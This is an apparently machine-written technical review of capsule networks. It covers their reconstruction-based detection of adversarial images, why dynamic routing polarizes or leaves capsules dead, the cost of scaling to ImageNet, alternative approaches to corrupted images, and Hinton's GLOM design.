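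Standard attacks of this kind fooled CapsNet on 99% of MNIST images, but the check caught every one that succeeded. It missed 19% of Carlini-Wagner attacks on MNIST. On SVHN, it was almost useless against an attacker who knew about it. Under the standard attack on Fashion-MNIST, CapsNet missed about twice as many attacks as the CNN that drew from the predicted class, although Qin and colleagues' abstract describes CapsNet as always better than the CNNs.

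They give two reasons why the method struggles with complex images. Pixel distance is a poor measure of whether two color photographs look alike, and the decoder has to redraw the whole picture, background included, from a capsule that represents only one object.

CapsNet's advantage also depended on the attack. Gu and colleagues repeated the Fashion-MNIST test and found that 78.2% of check-aware attacks on CapsNet succeeded undetected, compared with 81.2% of those on the CNN that drew from the predicted class. When they added the vote attack, CapsNet's figure rose to 86.1%.

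Qin, Frosst and colleagues (2020) strengthened the system in *Deflecting Adversarial Attacks* by adding capsules for the background and two more checks. One check flags an image if another class's capsule draws it more accurately than the winning capsule does. The other feeds the drawing back into the network and flags the image if the class changes. On CIFAR-10, with the false alarm rate still at 5%, 28.9% of attacks designed to evade the checks succeeded undetected. Two earlier detectors that didn't use capsules missed about 98%.

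This is the best adversarial result for a capsule network, but agreement cannot explain it because the network used only one routing pass. Gu and colleagues tested their vote attack only against the older check.

Some of the undetected attacks had visibly changed the digit. When the researchers showed SVHN images to people, 69.7% of the undetected black-box attacks looked like the target digit, compared with 14.3% of successful black-box attacks on a CNN. If people also see the target digit, the network has hardly made a mistake. But the attacks on the CNN did not have to pass any checks, so the attacker had less reason to make those images resemble the target digit. On CIFAR-10, the altered images did not reliably look like the target class.

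### Could the same check flag noise and artifacts?

On corrupted MNIST digits, Qin and colleagues' original check caught all of CapsNet's errors under Gaussian noise and fog, but only some of those under blur. It missed a third of the errors on rotated digits. This makes sense if the decoder cannot reproduce noise or fog but can reproduce a blurred or rotated digit. If so, a large artifact should be easy to flag, because it adds something unfamiliar to the input.

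The check may also reject noisy digits that the network recognises correctly, because the decoder tends to draw smooth ones. Suppose it draws exactly what it would have drawn for the clean digit. If the distance was D without noise, independent noise with a standard deviation of σ on each of the 784 pixels raises it to about

√(D² + 784σ²).

With D = 4 and σ = 0.2, the distance increases to 6.9. If θ were 6, the system would reject a correct answer. Setting the threshold on ordinary noisy recordings instead would reduce these false alarms but let more errors through.

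*Kernelized Capsule Networks* (2019) investigates a second warning signal, the entropy of the network's predictions, which is high when the network is undecided between classes. This signal might suit noisy data better because it wouldn't flag a noisy input that the network still recognises confidently, but it would miss inputs that the network confidently misclassifies.

Qin and colleagues counted only missed errors, so the practical value of their check for noise is unknown. Tests on recorded artifacts from eye blinks or loose electrodes are hard to find. A useful test would reject the same share of recordings with each method and compare accuracy on the rest.

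## Why does dynamic routing often fail to sort parts into wholes?

Dynamic routing fails to sort parts into wholes in two opposite ways. In a network with many child capsules, a few routing passes leave each child's output spread almost evenly over the parents. If the passes continue, each child ends up sending all its output to one parent, even when the evidence barely favors that parent. Networks with several capsule layers also lose many of their middle capsules during training, so routing has few capsules to choose from.

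### Routing against equal and random shares

Paik and colleagues tested whether routing is better than no routing. They put a capsule layer on top of ResNet-34, a 34-layer CNN, and trained it with five routing rules: dynamic routing, EM routing and three later designs called OptimCaps, GroupCaps and AttnCaps. They then trained the same networks with two substitutes. Uniform routing gives every link the same strength and never changes it, while random routing draws each strength at random between 0.8 and 1.2 on every pass. The average accuracies on CIFAR-10 over three runs were:

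| Rule | Uniform | Random | 2 passes | 3 passes | 10 passes |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Dynamic routing | 90.9% | 91.1% | 88.9% | 88.4% | 86.5% |
| EM routing | 93.0% | 93.2% | 92.8% | 92.6% | 92.4% |
| OptimCaps | 93.4% | 93.3% | 93.1% | 93.2% | 92.3% |
| GroupCaps | 91.4% | 91.3% | 91.2% | 91.5% | 90.3% |
| AttnCaps | 93.2% | 93.1% | 83.2% | 70.3% | 42.6% |

Only GroupCaps beat both substitutes, and its lead of 0.15 points is much smaller than the variation between runs. No rule clearly beat the substitutes on smallNORB either. After training on centred digits, networks using dynamic routing with three passes classified 96.4% of shifted digits correctly, compared with 99.0% for uniform routing.

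Paik and colleagues also trained networks with routing and switched it off for the test. With dynamic routing switched off, accuracy on smallNORB went from 91.1% to 91.4%. In a CapsNet trained briefly on MNIST, they compared the digit with the largest output before routing to the digit that received the largest total share afterwards. One choice was right and the other wrong for only 1.75% of images, so routing mostly kept the decision that the votes had already determined.

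However, ResNet-34 can recognise most of these images without capsules, so routing could add little. For dynamic routing, OptimCaps and AttnCaps, Paik and colleagues also averaged each feature over all positions before the capsule layer, which discards the layout that routing is meant to use when it compares votes. They kept the positions for EM routing, but their EM network misclassified about 9% of smallNORB images, compared with 1.8% for the network of Hinton and colleagues. They also tried a base of only two layers and report no improvement.

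Mitterreiter and colleagues made the same comparison with a five-layer convolutional base. On affNIST, uniform shares beat dynamic routing in all 21 networks by three to eight points, which agrees with the ablations by Gu and Tresp. On CIFAR-10, their table shows dynamic routing ahead in 19 of 21 networks and level in the other two, although their text says uniform shares did better. Routing's lead was usually one to three points, but three of the uniform networks hardly learned anything. The tables list the networks that did best with routing, which favors routing slightly. Even so, routing seems to help a modest network on photographs and hurt it on distorted digits.

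### Why repeated routing settles on one parent

Sabour and colleagues wanted each active capsule to have a single parent, as in a parse tree, so polarization is partly intended. But routing moves towards it even when the evidence is unclear.

The reason lies in the quantity that dynamic routing minimizes, whose existence Hinton and colleagues had doubted. If z(j) is the length of parent j's total before squashing, the function given in *The Convergence of Dynamic Routing between Capsules* is

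E = −Σⱼ [ z(j) − arctan z(j) ].

This formula comes from the squashing function. The slope of z − arctan z is

1 − 1/(1 + z²) = z²/(1 + z²),

which is exactly the length that squashing gives to a total of length z. It follows that when child i's share to parent j rises slightly, E falls at the rate v(j) · vote(i,j). This is the agreement that routing adds to the score b(i,j). Each pass therefore moves the scores downhill on E, while the softmax keeps every child's shares positive and adding up to 1. The paper proves that E falls on every pass until the shares stop changing.

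E is lower, and therefore better, when a child concentrates its output on one parent. Suppose a single child casts a vote of length 1 for each of two parents, A and B, so the evidence is balanced. If the child splits its output equally, each parent has z = 0.5 and contributes 0.036 to the sum, which makes E = −0.073. If the child sends everything to A, then z = 1 for A and E = −0.215.

The same holds for any number of children. The function z − arctan z curves upward, and z is the length of a weighted sum of votes, so the sum over parents is a convex function of the shares. The minus sign makes E concave. Along any straight line between two ways of dividing the output, a concave function is lowest at one of the ends. If a child splits its output between parents A and B, the ends are giving all of that output to A and giving it all to B, and at least one of these two options has an E no higher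 than the split. Repeating this for every split leaves each child with one parent without raising E. The lowest value of E is therefore at a corner of the region of allowed shares, where each child has a single parent.

Paik and colleagues point out that a child can stay split between parents only if its agreements with them are exactly equal, so that its scores rise equally. If parent A has a slightly larger share, A's output moves closer to the child's vote, which increases their agreement and then A's share. After ten passes, most links in Paik and colleagues' networks had dropped to zero. They saw the same tendency in EM routing, where a parent's bell curve can shrink around a single vote. *Neural Network Encapsulation* (2018) reports stronger polarization under EM routing than under dynamic routing.

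### What extra passes do to an artifact

The earlier example with two real parts and one artifact shows the effect on a stray vote. After three passes, routing had brought the tilt of parent A down from 27 to 19 degrees. Continuing the calculation gives:

| Pass | Share of real parts to A | Artifact's share to A | Tilt of A |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | 0.75 | 0.53 | 19° |
| 6 | 0.96 | 0.57 | 16° |
| 10 | 1.00 | 0.65 | 18° |
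| 20 | 1.00 | 0.97 | 26° |

At first A's pose keeps improving, because the shares that the real parts send to A rise faster than the artifact's share. Once the real parts send everything to A, their shares cannot rise any further, but the artifact's share can. Eventually all three children send everything to A, so their relative weights are the same as on the first pass and the tilt returns to 27 degrees.

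Assigning the artifact to B would have given a better corner, with E at −1.107 instead of the −1.086 that routing reached, and A's pose would have been exactly right. Routing starts from equal shares and only moves downhill, so it can end in the wrong corner.

A hard assignment can also send a real part with a noisy pose to the wrong parent. Suppose noise has changed a part's votes so that its agreement is 0.20 per pass with the correct parent and 0.22 with a wrong one. If these are the only parents and the agreements stay constant, the correct parent still receives 49% of the part's output on the third pass. After 300 updates it receives about 0.2%, so the routing weights no longer reflect how close the two agreements are.

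### Stopping early

Stopping after three passes prevents most of this damage, but routing may not have sorted anything by then. How much it sorts in three passes depends on the number of child capsules.

Suppose the weighted votes for the correct parent in CapsNet sum to a vector of length 3, which squashes to 0.9. With shares of 0.1, the 1,152 votes need to contribute an average of 3 / (0.1 × 1,152), or 0.026, in the parent's direction, so the average agreement is 0.9 times that, about 0.023. Three routing passes update the shares twice, which raises the average child's share from 0.100 to 0.104 if the other parents' scores stay at zero. With 32 children, each vote would have to contribute 36 times as much to reach the same total, and two updates would raise the share to about 0.38.

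This would explain two findings that seem to conflict. Zhao and colleagues found that most shares in a full-sized CapsNet stayed at 0.1, whereas Paik and colleagues saw strong polarization. ResNet-34 has 512 features after averaging, enough for only 32 capsules of 16 numbers, so shares should polarize much faster there.

Researchers also disagree about whether routing should concentrate each child's shares more or less. *Learning Compositional Structures for Deep Learning* (2020) argues that a parse tree requires each child to favor one parent strongly, and that a capsule network with evenly spread shares combines parts in much the same way as a CNN. It adds a training penalty for spreading the shares. *Capsule Networks Do Not Need to Model Everything* (2022) also finds widely spread shares in trained networks and tries to make them more selective. Paik and colleagues instead want a routing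 rule that allows for uncertainty.

These aims are compatible if a child capsule sends most of its output to one parent when its evidence is clear and spreads it across several when it is not. *On Learning and Learned Data Representation by Capsule Networks* (2018) comes close to this view. It measured the entropy of the shares in EM routing, found that it fell as training progressed, and distinguished an "appropriate" fall from an "excessive" one. Dynamic routing has no built-in way to make this distinction. The number of passes and the length of the votes largely determine how strongly a child favors one parent.

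### Why a capsule layer cannot recognise a minus sign

Peer, Stabinger and Rodríguez-Sánchez (2021), in *Limitation of Capsule Networks*, prove that dynamic routing gives the same answer if every number entering a capsule layer changes sign. The proof follows the routing steps:

1. Each vote is a matrix times the child's output, so negating the outputs negates every vote.
2. On the first pass the shares are equal. Each parent's total therefore changes sign but not length, and so does its squashed output.
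3. The agreements stay the same, because (−v) · (−vote) = v · vote. The scores and the next shares are therefore the same too.
4. The same reasoning applies to every later pass, and then to the next capsule layer.

The network determines the class from the lengths of the last capsules, which are the same for both inputs. EM routing also gives both inputs the same class. Negating the votes moves their mean to the opposite side of zero, but each vote stays the same distance from the mean, so the spreads, shares and activations do not change.

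CapsNet avoids the problem because it has only one routing step. According to Peer and colleagues, its child capsules contain no negative numbers, so an input and its negative can never both occur. Capsules in later layers can contain numbers of either sign, so the problem arises in networks with more capsule layers.

The repair is to add a bias, a learned vector that does not depend on the input, to each parent's total:

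s(j) = Σᵢ c(i,j) × vote(i,j) + bias(j).

For example, if the votes add up to (2, 0) and the bias is (1, 0), the total has length 3. Negating the votes gives (−2, 0) + (1, 0) = (−1, 0), which has length 1. Squashing reduces these lengths to 0.9 and 0.5, so the network can distinguish the two inputs. For EM routing, Peer and colleagues add the bias to each vote.

They tested this with 1,200 small networks that had to decide whether a number was positive or negative. The networks with the bias were highly accurate, but none of those without it did better than guessing. The bias also made deeper networks trainable. With dynamic routing and no bias, accuracy on MNIST fell from 99.4% with four layers to 9.8% with five, but a five-layer network with the bias reached 99.3%. With EM routing and ten layers, the bias raised accuracy from 35.3% to 99.1%.

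Sign blindness may not be what stopped the deep networks from learning. A bias also gives a capsule some output when it receives almost no input, which keeps the signal from fading through the layers, and the experiment does not separate the two effects. The extra layers brought little benefit. On SVHN, the accuracy of dynamic routing with the bias fell from 93.0% with three layers to 87.1% with six.

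### Nearly fixed routes

If routing built a parse tree for each image, a child capsule's main parent would depend on what the image showed. Mitterreiter and colleagues looked for this in 121 network designs with one to eight routing steps. They trained 81 on digits for the affNIST test and 40 on CIFAR-10.

They measured how much a child's shares vary from image to image. For a child with n possible parents, the measure is

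rate(i) = (1/n) Σⱼ std(c(i,j)) / √[ (1/n)(1 − 1/n) ],

where std is the standard deviation over all the images. The square root is the standard deviation for an ideal child that always picks one parent and picks each of them equally often. A rate of 1 matches the ideal, and a rate of 0 means that the shares never change. Multiplying the rate by n gives a rough number of parents among which the child switches.

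They trained ten copies of a network with four routing steps and 16 capsules in every layer but the last. The averages were:

| Layer | Live capsules | Rate | Parents among which a child switches |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 16.0 | 0.30 | 4.5 |
| 2 | 14.9 | 0.25 | 1.7 |
| 3 | 7.0 | 0.30 | 1.8 |
| 4 | 5.9 | 0.38 | 3.8 |
| Output | 10.0 | – | – |

Mitterreiter and colleagues conclude that routes in the middle layers are almost fixed, but the rates hardly differ between layers. The number of parents is low in the middle layers mainly because few live parents remain there. The measure does show that routing responds much less to the image than a parse tree would require. It does not show that each child always uses one route, because a child that always divides its output evenly also gets a low score.

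The first layer also departs from the theory, because all 16 of its capsules were active for every image instead of switching on only when a particular part was present. In such a network, noise can only change the poses of capsules that are already on, rather than create a false part by turning a capsule on. This makes stray parts harder to single out.

### How capsules die

Mitterreiter and colleagues call a capsule dead if its length stays close to zero for all images. By the fourth layer, about ten of the 16 capsules were dead. The best network with five routing steps had 32 capsules per layer, but in one layer only three were alive.

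A dead capsule cannot recover because of the way networks learn. Training changes each weight according to its gradient, the rate at which the loss changes with that weight. For a capsule i in a middle layer, the gradients are

gradient of W(i,j) = [gradient of vote(i,j)] × u(i)

gradient of u(i) = Σⱼ W(i,j) × [gradient of vote(i,j)],

leaving out the transposes. If the capsule's output u(i) is almost zero, its outgoing matrices receive almost no correction. If those matrices are also small, almost no correction reaches u(i). Each keeps the other small, and in the limit both stay at zero. This is a case of the vanishing gradient problem, in which the training signal fades before it reaches the earlier layers. The class capsules escape it because the margin loss acts directly on their lengths.

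The original squashing function worsens the problem by roughly squaring the length of short vectors. A length of 0.1 becomes 0.01 after one layer and 0.0001 after two, unless the matrices stretch it again. Mitterreiter and colleagues used a gentler function, 1 − e^(−z), which turns 0.1 into 0.095, but many capsules still died.

The softmax allows this starvation because it makes each child distribute its whole output but does not ensure that every parent receives some. Mitterreiter and colleagues contrast this with self-attention, the weighting method in transformers, where the weights of the inputs to each receiver add up to 1, so no receiver can lose its entire input to a competitor.

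A network can still classify well with few live capsules. Six vectors of eight numbers can easily encode ten classes, and the networks in the table reached 99.2% accuracy on undistorted digits. Mitterreiter and colleagues argue that six capsules cannot carry separate information about ten digits, but their argument assumes one capsule per digit. *Mitigating Vanishing Activations in Deep CapsNets Using Channel Pruning* (2024) describes a network with six intermediate capsule layers in which most capsules in the last two layers were nearly dead, but accuracy stayed at about 76%. With a seventh layer, every intermediate capsule died and accuracy dropped to 10%.

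### Replacing routing with stored averages

If routes hardly change between images, a network should be able to store them. Zhao, Kleinhans and colleagues tried this in *Fast Inference in Capsule Networks Using Accumulated Routing Coefficients* (2019) to make CapsNet faster. They trained it normally, recorded the final shares for every training image and averaged them within each class, so the shares to the capsule for 3, for example, came from images of 3s. This gave one fixed table of 1,152 by 10 shares, which they used for all test images.

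They did this for the usual softmax and for their own Max-Min formula, which sets each child's lowest share to 0 and its highest to 1:

| Shares | MNIST | MNIST with backgrounds | Rotated MNIST | Fashion-MNIST | CIFAR-10 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Max-Min, routed | 99.55% | 93.09% | 95.42% | 92.07% | 75.92% |
| Max-Min, stored | 99.43% | 92.93% | 95.04% | 91.52% | 70.33% |
| Softmax, routed | 99.28% | 89.08% | 93.72% | 90.52% | 73.65% |
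| Softmax, stored | 98.92% | 84.34% | 84.13% | 80.16% | 47.11% |

With Max-Min, using stored shares lowered accuracy by about half a point or less on the four simpler datasets. The drop was only 0.16 points on the digits with backgrounds, the dataset most relevant to noise. If routing had been finding and discarding the background separately in each image, a fixed table of shares should have done much worse. A fixed table can still give little weight to child capsules that are usually unhelpful, but it cannot adjust for an artifact in a single image.

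Routing each image separately did matter on CIFAR-10, where using stored shares instead lowered accuracy by 5.6 points. Zhao and colleagues explain that the same part often belongs to several classes. Cars and trucks both have wheels, for example, and planes and ships often appear against similar colors. Stored shares are averaged over many images, so they can't show whether a wheel in a particular image belongs to a car or a truck.

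The softmax results are harder to interpret. Zhao and colleagues applied the softmax a second time, to the averages, which flattens them. An average share of 0.5 becomes about 0.15 if the other nine are equal. The stored table was therefore close to uniform, and using it was almost the same as switching routing off. Accuracy on CIFAR-10 fell by 26.5 points, although most of the routed shares had been close to 0.1 as well, so the few that differ must matter a great deal on photographs. Paik and colleagues found no such loss when they switched routing off on smallNORB, perhaps because ResNet-34 had already extracted most of the features needed for classification. The softmax figure is also imprecise, with a standard deviation of almost nine points over five runs.

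### Are these faults of the capsule idea?

Sabour and colleagues wrote in 2017 that there are "many possible ways to implement the general idea of capsules" and that they aimed only to show that one simple version worked. A defender of capsules can therefore argue that the faults lie in particular algorithms rather than in the general idea.

For sign blindness the reply is correct. The bias removes the fault completely and adds only 0.07% more parameters to a five-layer network.

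The reply also works fairly well for polarization, which arises from a feedback loop between shares and parents. Self-routing avoids this loop by computing the shares directly from each child's pose. EM routing does polarize, but reassigning the votes still greatly reduced its error rate on smallNORB. An imperfect routing rule can therefore be useful, at least in a network that depends on it. Nobody has shown a rule that commits a child to a parent only when the evidence justifies it.

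Dead capsules are a harder problem for defenders of routing. In *Vanishing Activations*, Everett, Zhong and Leontidis (2023) trained networks with one to ten capsule layers on five datasets, using EM routing, variational Bayes routing and self-routing. Capsules died under all three methods, and more died in deeper networks. In a ten-layer EM network trained on photographs of ten dog breeds, many capsules were active after the first round of training, but all were dead by the 50th, and accuracy was 11.9%, little better than guessing.

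Everett and colleagues attribute the failure to the fact that each design multiplies poses by activations at some point. The activations are often small, so less information gets through with every layer. Self-routing performed best, which suggests that clustering the votes adds to the problem but is not its only cause. Hinton and colleagues had already encountered dead capsules in 2018. They avoided them in a network with three routing steps by requiring only a small gap between the right class and the others at first, then increasing the required gap during training.

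The idea of a capsule may still be sound. Ordinary deep networks once had vanishing gradients too, and researchers found ways around them, such as shortcuts that carry a signal past several layers. Everett and colleagues note that shortcuts have made deeper capsule networks easier to train, but not more accurate than shallow ones.

Testing the idea behind capsule networks requires separating what they assume about images from the method they use to find the parts. In *Capsule Networks – A Probabilistic Perspective*, Smith, Schut and colleagues (2020) wrote the assumptions as a probabilistic model of how objects and their parts produce an image, which let them examine the model without relying on any one routing algorithm. They found failures both in the assumptions and in the fast approximations that networks use to infer the parts. In their survey, De Sousa Ribeiro and colleagues trace part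 of the difficulty to identifying the objects, and suggest that the model itself may need to change, in which case a better routing rule would not be enough.

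## Can capsule networks be scaled up to compete with other ways of resisting noise?

Capsule networks have not so far been scaled up enough to compete. The best ImageNet accuracy for a capsule network that Mitterreiter and colleagues could cite in 2023 was 60.07%, about 30 points behind the leading networks of the time. Scores for capsule networks on ImageNet-C, the standard set of corrupted photographs, are hard to find. Part of the reason is that the number of votes, and with it the amount of computation, grows with both the size of the image and the number of classes.

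### The cost of one routing layer

CapsNet's routing layer has about 1.5 million weights (1,152 children × 10 parents × 8 × 16). For every image, it produces 11,520 votes of 16 numbers each, or 184,320 numbers. Each routing pass uses all of these numbers to compute the parents' totals, and every pass except the last uses them again to update the scores.

On small images of digits, computing the votes and running three routing passes takes only about 2.4 million multiplications, compared with 191 million for CapsNet's second convolution. But with ImageNet's 1,000 classes instead of ten digits, the layer that computes the votes would need 147 million weights and produce 1.15 million votes per image.

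Larger images add child capsules. If CapsNet's first two layers ran unchanged on an image 224 pixels wide, a common size for ImageNet, the second layer would have a 104-by-104 grid and 346,112 child capsules. With 1,000 parent capsules, the network would have 44 billion weights and produce 346 million votes per image. At four bytes per number, those votes would fill about 22 gigabytes of memory.

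Sharing each matrix across all positions would cut the number of weights to about 4 million but leave the number of votes unchanged. In practice, designers first shrink the image with convolutional layers, so the capsules do less of the processing.

*Neural Network Encapsulation* measured the cost by building six-layer networks with and without routing and running them on CIFAR-10:

| Network | Size (Mb) | Images per batch | Seconds per batch | Error rate |
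|---|---|---|---|---|
| Dynamic routing | 151 | 8 | 0.444 | 14.28% |
| EM routing | 152 | 4 | 0.957 | 12.66% |
| CNN with the same layer shapes | 24 | 128 | 0.026 | 14.43% |
| CNN of similar size | 147 | 128 | 0.146 | 12.09% |
| EncapNet | 61 | 128 | 0.061 | 11.93% |

If the times are for the batch sizes shown, dynamic routing took almost 50 times as long per image as the CNN of similar size, and EM routing took about 200 times as long. EM routing's error rate was 0.6 percentage points higher than that CNN's, so its main disadvantage here was speed, which matters more as datasets grow.

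### Results on photographs

In 2017, Sabour and colleagues reported a 10.6% error rate on CIFAR-10 by combining seven capsule networks. Each network processed patches only 24 pixels wide, which kept the number of child capsules to about 1,000. Later researchers reduced the error rate to around 7% or 8% by putting capsules on top of deeper CNNs. A large vision transformer pretrained on a much larger set of images had an error rate of 0.85%.

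The gap is wider with more classes. *Interpretable part-whole hierarchies and conceptual-semantic relationships in neural networks* (Garau, Bisagno and colleagues, 2022) compares published results on CIFAR-100, which has 100 classes of small photographs. CapsNet's error rate was 82%, against about 28% for two standard CNNs, although the CNNs were pretrained on ImageNet.

A capsule network that used attention to route its votes reached 60.07% accuracy on ImageNet, roughly the same as AlexNet. Mitterreiter and colleagues cite accuracies of 90.88% for the leading transformer and 90.02% for the leading CNN. They add that nobody had shown the original CapsNet working on ImageNet.

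Those leading networks were also trained with far more computing power and data, so the 30-point gap does not reflect the capsule design alone. But making capsule networks deeper, the obvious way to close the gap, tends to make capsules in the later layers stop activating. Recent work has often used small images, such as the CIFAR-10 images Babaei and colleagues used in 2025.

### Making routing cheaper

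One way to scale up capsule networks is to share weights between capsules, as DeepCaps does in some layers. Rahoof and colleagues note in *CapsBeam* that DeepCaps has 68% fewer parameters than CapsNet.

EncapNet, the last network in the table above, goes further by dropping the repeated routing. It builds each parent from two learned convolutions. One takes input from the parent's direct counterpart in the layer below, and the other from the remaining types of capsule. The network learns how to weight the two. This design made it faster than the CNN of similar accuracy, but it no longer checks whether the votes agree.

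Attention-based routing still makes some kind of comparison, but usually once rather than repeatedly. Garau and colleagues list a capsule network with self-attention routing that has only 0.2 million parameters, against CapsNet's 6.8 million. Its error rates, 0.26% on MNIST and 2.54% on smallNORB, were almost the same as CapsNet's. They list no result for it on CIFAR-10 or CIFAR-100, so the reduction in parameters may not carry over to photographs.

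Other researchers keep dynamic routing and remove capsules. In *FastCaps*, Rahoof, Chaturvedi and Shafique (2025) ran CapsNet on a cheap FPGA, a chip whose circuits can be reconfigured. They scored each slice of a convolutional filter by the size of its weights and of the weights connected to it in neighbouring layers, then deleted the lowest-scoring slices. This left 252 of the 1,152 child capsules for MNIST. They also replaced the exponentials in the softmax with a short polynomial, rewrote the divisions and ran more of the steps in parallel.

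The original network classified five digits per second on this chip. Pruning raised that to 82, and the simplified routing raised it another 16-fold, to 1,351, which suggests that routing took most of the time after pruning. The 270-fold total somewhat overstates the improvement, because the original network was too large for the chip to run with the same optimizations.

On MNIST, pruning the network to 0.35% of its weights raised the error rate only from 0.67% to 0.92%. On Fashion-MNIST, Rahoof and colleagues report losing less than one point of accuracy after removing 98.84% of the weights, but their results show a loss of 1.5 points after removing slightly fewer. They also say that pruning cut the routing weights "up to 1280 times", but 1,280 is the number of weights per child capsule (10 × 16 × 8). Going from 1,152 child capsules to 252 cuts the number of routing weights by a factor of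 4.6.

Pruning could make the network less robust to noise. It leaves 252 votes instead of 1,152, and if their errors are independent, the error in their average would be about twice as large. *FastCaps* reports accuracy only on clean images, so whether this happens is unknown.

In *CapsBeam*, Rahoof and colleagues similarly pruned an ultrasound network, removing 85% of its weights. This reduced the work per image from 28.8 billion operations to about 6 billion but slightly lowered contrast. With further optimizations, the time per image on an FPGA fell from 1.35 to 0.48 seconds, faster than the two other small networks they tested. The computation for routing is manageable there because routing runs separately at each pixel, between small groups of capsules. Larger capsule networks could also route locally, but they would then need many layers to assemble a whole object.

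### Other ways to handle corrupted images

Someone who only wants a classifier that copes with noise has several alternatives, and none of them involves parts and wholes.

The most direct way to resist noise is to train on altered images. Mixup blends pairs of training images, and AugMix puts an image through several chains of random alterations and mixes the results. *Distilling Vision Transformers for Distortion-Robust Representation Learning* (2026) describes both as ways to expose a network to more kinds of corruption, but notes that training on specific corruptions does not carry over to new ones. Mu and Gilmer had found much the same with digits.

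Another option is to filter or denoise the image before classifying it. A low-pass filter smooths the image, as in Roy and colleagues' experiment, while a denoising network learns to predict the clean image from the noisy one. A low-pass filter cannot help with blur, because blur is already a kind of averaging.

Combining several models also helps, because they make different mistakes. *CORE-STACK+* (2026) learns how to combine models and reports a mean corruption error on ImageNet-C 4.2 points lower than that of deep ensembles, which combine separately trained copies of a network. The improvement was largest for noise.

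Large-scale pretraining gives a network a wider range of images to learn from. CLIP, for example, learns to match images with their captions and can then classify a photograph by comparing it with a written description of each class. But *SwordBench* (2026) found that CLIP's accuracy on ImageNet-C dropped visibly from the third of five levels of Gaussian noise onward.

A further possibility is to adapt the network to each test image, without knowing the correct answer. One such method, TTT-MAE, hides parts of the image and briefly trains the network to fill them in. Modi and Rawat (2024), in *Asynchronous Perception Machine for Test Time Training*, proposed another, known as APM. A small network starts from random weights for every image. CLIP encodes the image once, and the small network trains for about 20 rounds to reproduce that encoding, then classifies the image from its own version.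 These are some of the accuracies on ImageNet-C at the highest severity:

| Corruption | OpenCLIP | TTT-MAE | APM |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gaussian noise | 26.0% | 30.5% | 28.7% |
| Shot noise | 28.2% | 33.0% | 33.1% |
| Impulse noise | 28.1% | 32.4% | 33.0% |
| Motion blur | 37.7% | 41.9% | 44.1% |
| Fog | 58.3% | 44.7% | 64.8% |
| Reduced contrast | 47.0% | 9.8% | 51.9% |
| JPEG compression | 62.7% | 63.0% | 68.4% |
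| Average of all 15 | 44.2% | 43.3% | 49.7% |

The averages here come from the 15 separate results. The paper's own averages of 42.1%, 44.4% and 50.3% make APM's lead over OpenCLIP look larger than it is.

APM and TTT-MAE perform about equally well on noise, and low-contrast images alone account for more than 40% of APM's overall lead over TTT-MAE. APM's lead over OpenCLIP is puzzling because the small network learns only from CLIP's encoding of the corrupted image, and a perfect copy of that encoding would give exactly CLIP's answer. The improvement must come from imperfect copying or from some other difference in the set-up.

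Adapting at test time does not always help much. *Prototype-Based Test-Time Adaptation of Vision-Language Models* (2026) raised a CLIP model's average accuracy on ImageNet-C from 25.7% to 26.3%. An older method in the same comparison lowered accuracy under Gaussian noise from 13.0% to 9.6%. This CLIP model started from a much lower accuracy than Modi and Rawat's model, so the two sets of results are not comparable.

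A capsule network would need to be far more robust than OpenCLIP to compete on this benchmark. To match APM at the highest severity, it would have to keep 83% of its 60.07% accuracy on clean photographs. OpenCLIP kept roughly 58% of its accuracy, assuming its clean ImageNet score was close to the 76.2% of a CLIP network of the same design.

### GLOM: part-whole trees without routing

In *How to represent part-whole hierarchies in a neural network* (2021), Hinton himself proposed a design without routing, called GLOM after the slang "glom together". In a capsule network, particular neurons stand for particular parts, and routing has to connect them differently for each image. Many of these neurons are unused in a typical image because the parts they stand for are absent.

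GLOM instead divides the image into patches and gives each patch a column of vectors, one for each level of the hierarchy. For a patch on the tip of a nose, the lowest vector might describe a nostril, the next a nose and the next a face. All the columns use the same weights. Patches that belong to the same nose should end up with nearly identical vectors at the nose level, and patches across the whole face should match at the face level. Hinton calls each group of matching vectors an island. The islands form the parse tree, so GLOM doesn't have to assign parts to parents.

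The vectors reach agreement over several rounds. In each round, a vector moves to a weighted average of four things:

- its previous value;
- a prediction from the level below in the same column;
- a prediction from the level above in the same column;
- an average of the vectors at the same level in other columns, with more weight on similar ones.

In Garau and colleagues' version, the weight that a patch with vector x gives to a patch with vector y is proportional to exp(β × x · y), where β sets how selective the network is. Suppose two undamaged patches have the vector (1, 0) and a patch damaged by noise has (0, 1). With β = 1, an undamaged patch gives the damaged one 16% of its attention. With β = 5, that falls to 0.3%, and the damaged patch gives 99% of its attention to itself.

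The damaged patch can therefore remain an island of its own, whereas in CapsNet every child capsule has to distribute its whole output among the parents. The computing resources GLOM needs also don't depend on how many kinds of object exist, since a column holds one vector per level. But every level keeps the full resolution of the image, and the attention step compares many pairs of patches.

*Testing GLOM's ability to infer wholes from ambiguous parts* (2022) tried the idea on a problem like Hinton's eye-or-wheel circle. An ambiguous part makes several predictions about its whole, and the network chooses among them by attending to similar predictions from other parts. A simplified GLOM formed the correct islands and coped with strong noise in its input. This is encouraging for agreement as a filter, but the input was ellipses, each described by a few numbers rather than by pixels, so the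 network never had to find the parts in a noisy image.

### What GLOM has achieved on real images

Garau and colleagues called their version Agglomerator. Sambugaro, Garau and colleagues (2024), in *Agglomerator++*, then made it much smaller and trained it first to fill in hidden patches of images:

| Network | Parameters (millions) | CIFAR-10 error | CIFAR-100 error |
|---|---|---|---|
| CapsNet | 6.8 | 10.6% | 82.0% |
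| Agglomerator | 72.0 | 11.15% | 40.97% |
| Agglomerator++ | 1.3 | 9.35% | 35.6% |
| SparseSwin (a transformer) | 17.6 | 2.57% | 14.65% |

On CIFAR-100, both versions are far better than CapsNet and far worse than the transformer.

It is unclear how much agreement contributes. Removing attention between patches from Agglomerator barely changed its error rate on CIFAR-10 (12.7% without it and 12.8% with it, after a short training run). In Agglomerator++, the same change raised the error rate from 9.35% to 13.99%. But attention also lets patches exchange information, so the increase may not be due only to the loss of agreement. Removing the extra loss term that encourages islands of agreement raised the error rate only to 9.57%.

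The islands themselves do not form as Hinton intended. They should grow from one level to the next as parts merge into wholes, making neighbouring vectors more alike. In *Agreement aware and dissimilarity oriented GLOM*, Zeng, Song and colleagues (2025) found that Agglomerator's vectors varied more at the top level than at the bottom. They added a step that draws similar vectors together and pushes dissimilar ones apart, which made the top level smoother than the bottom. They also shrank the top level's output before classification to save parameters.

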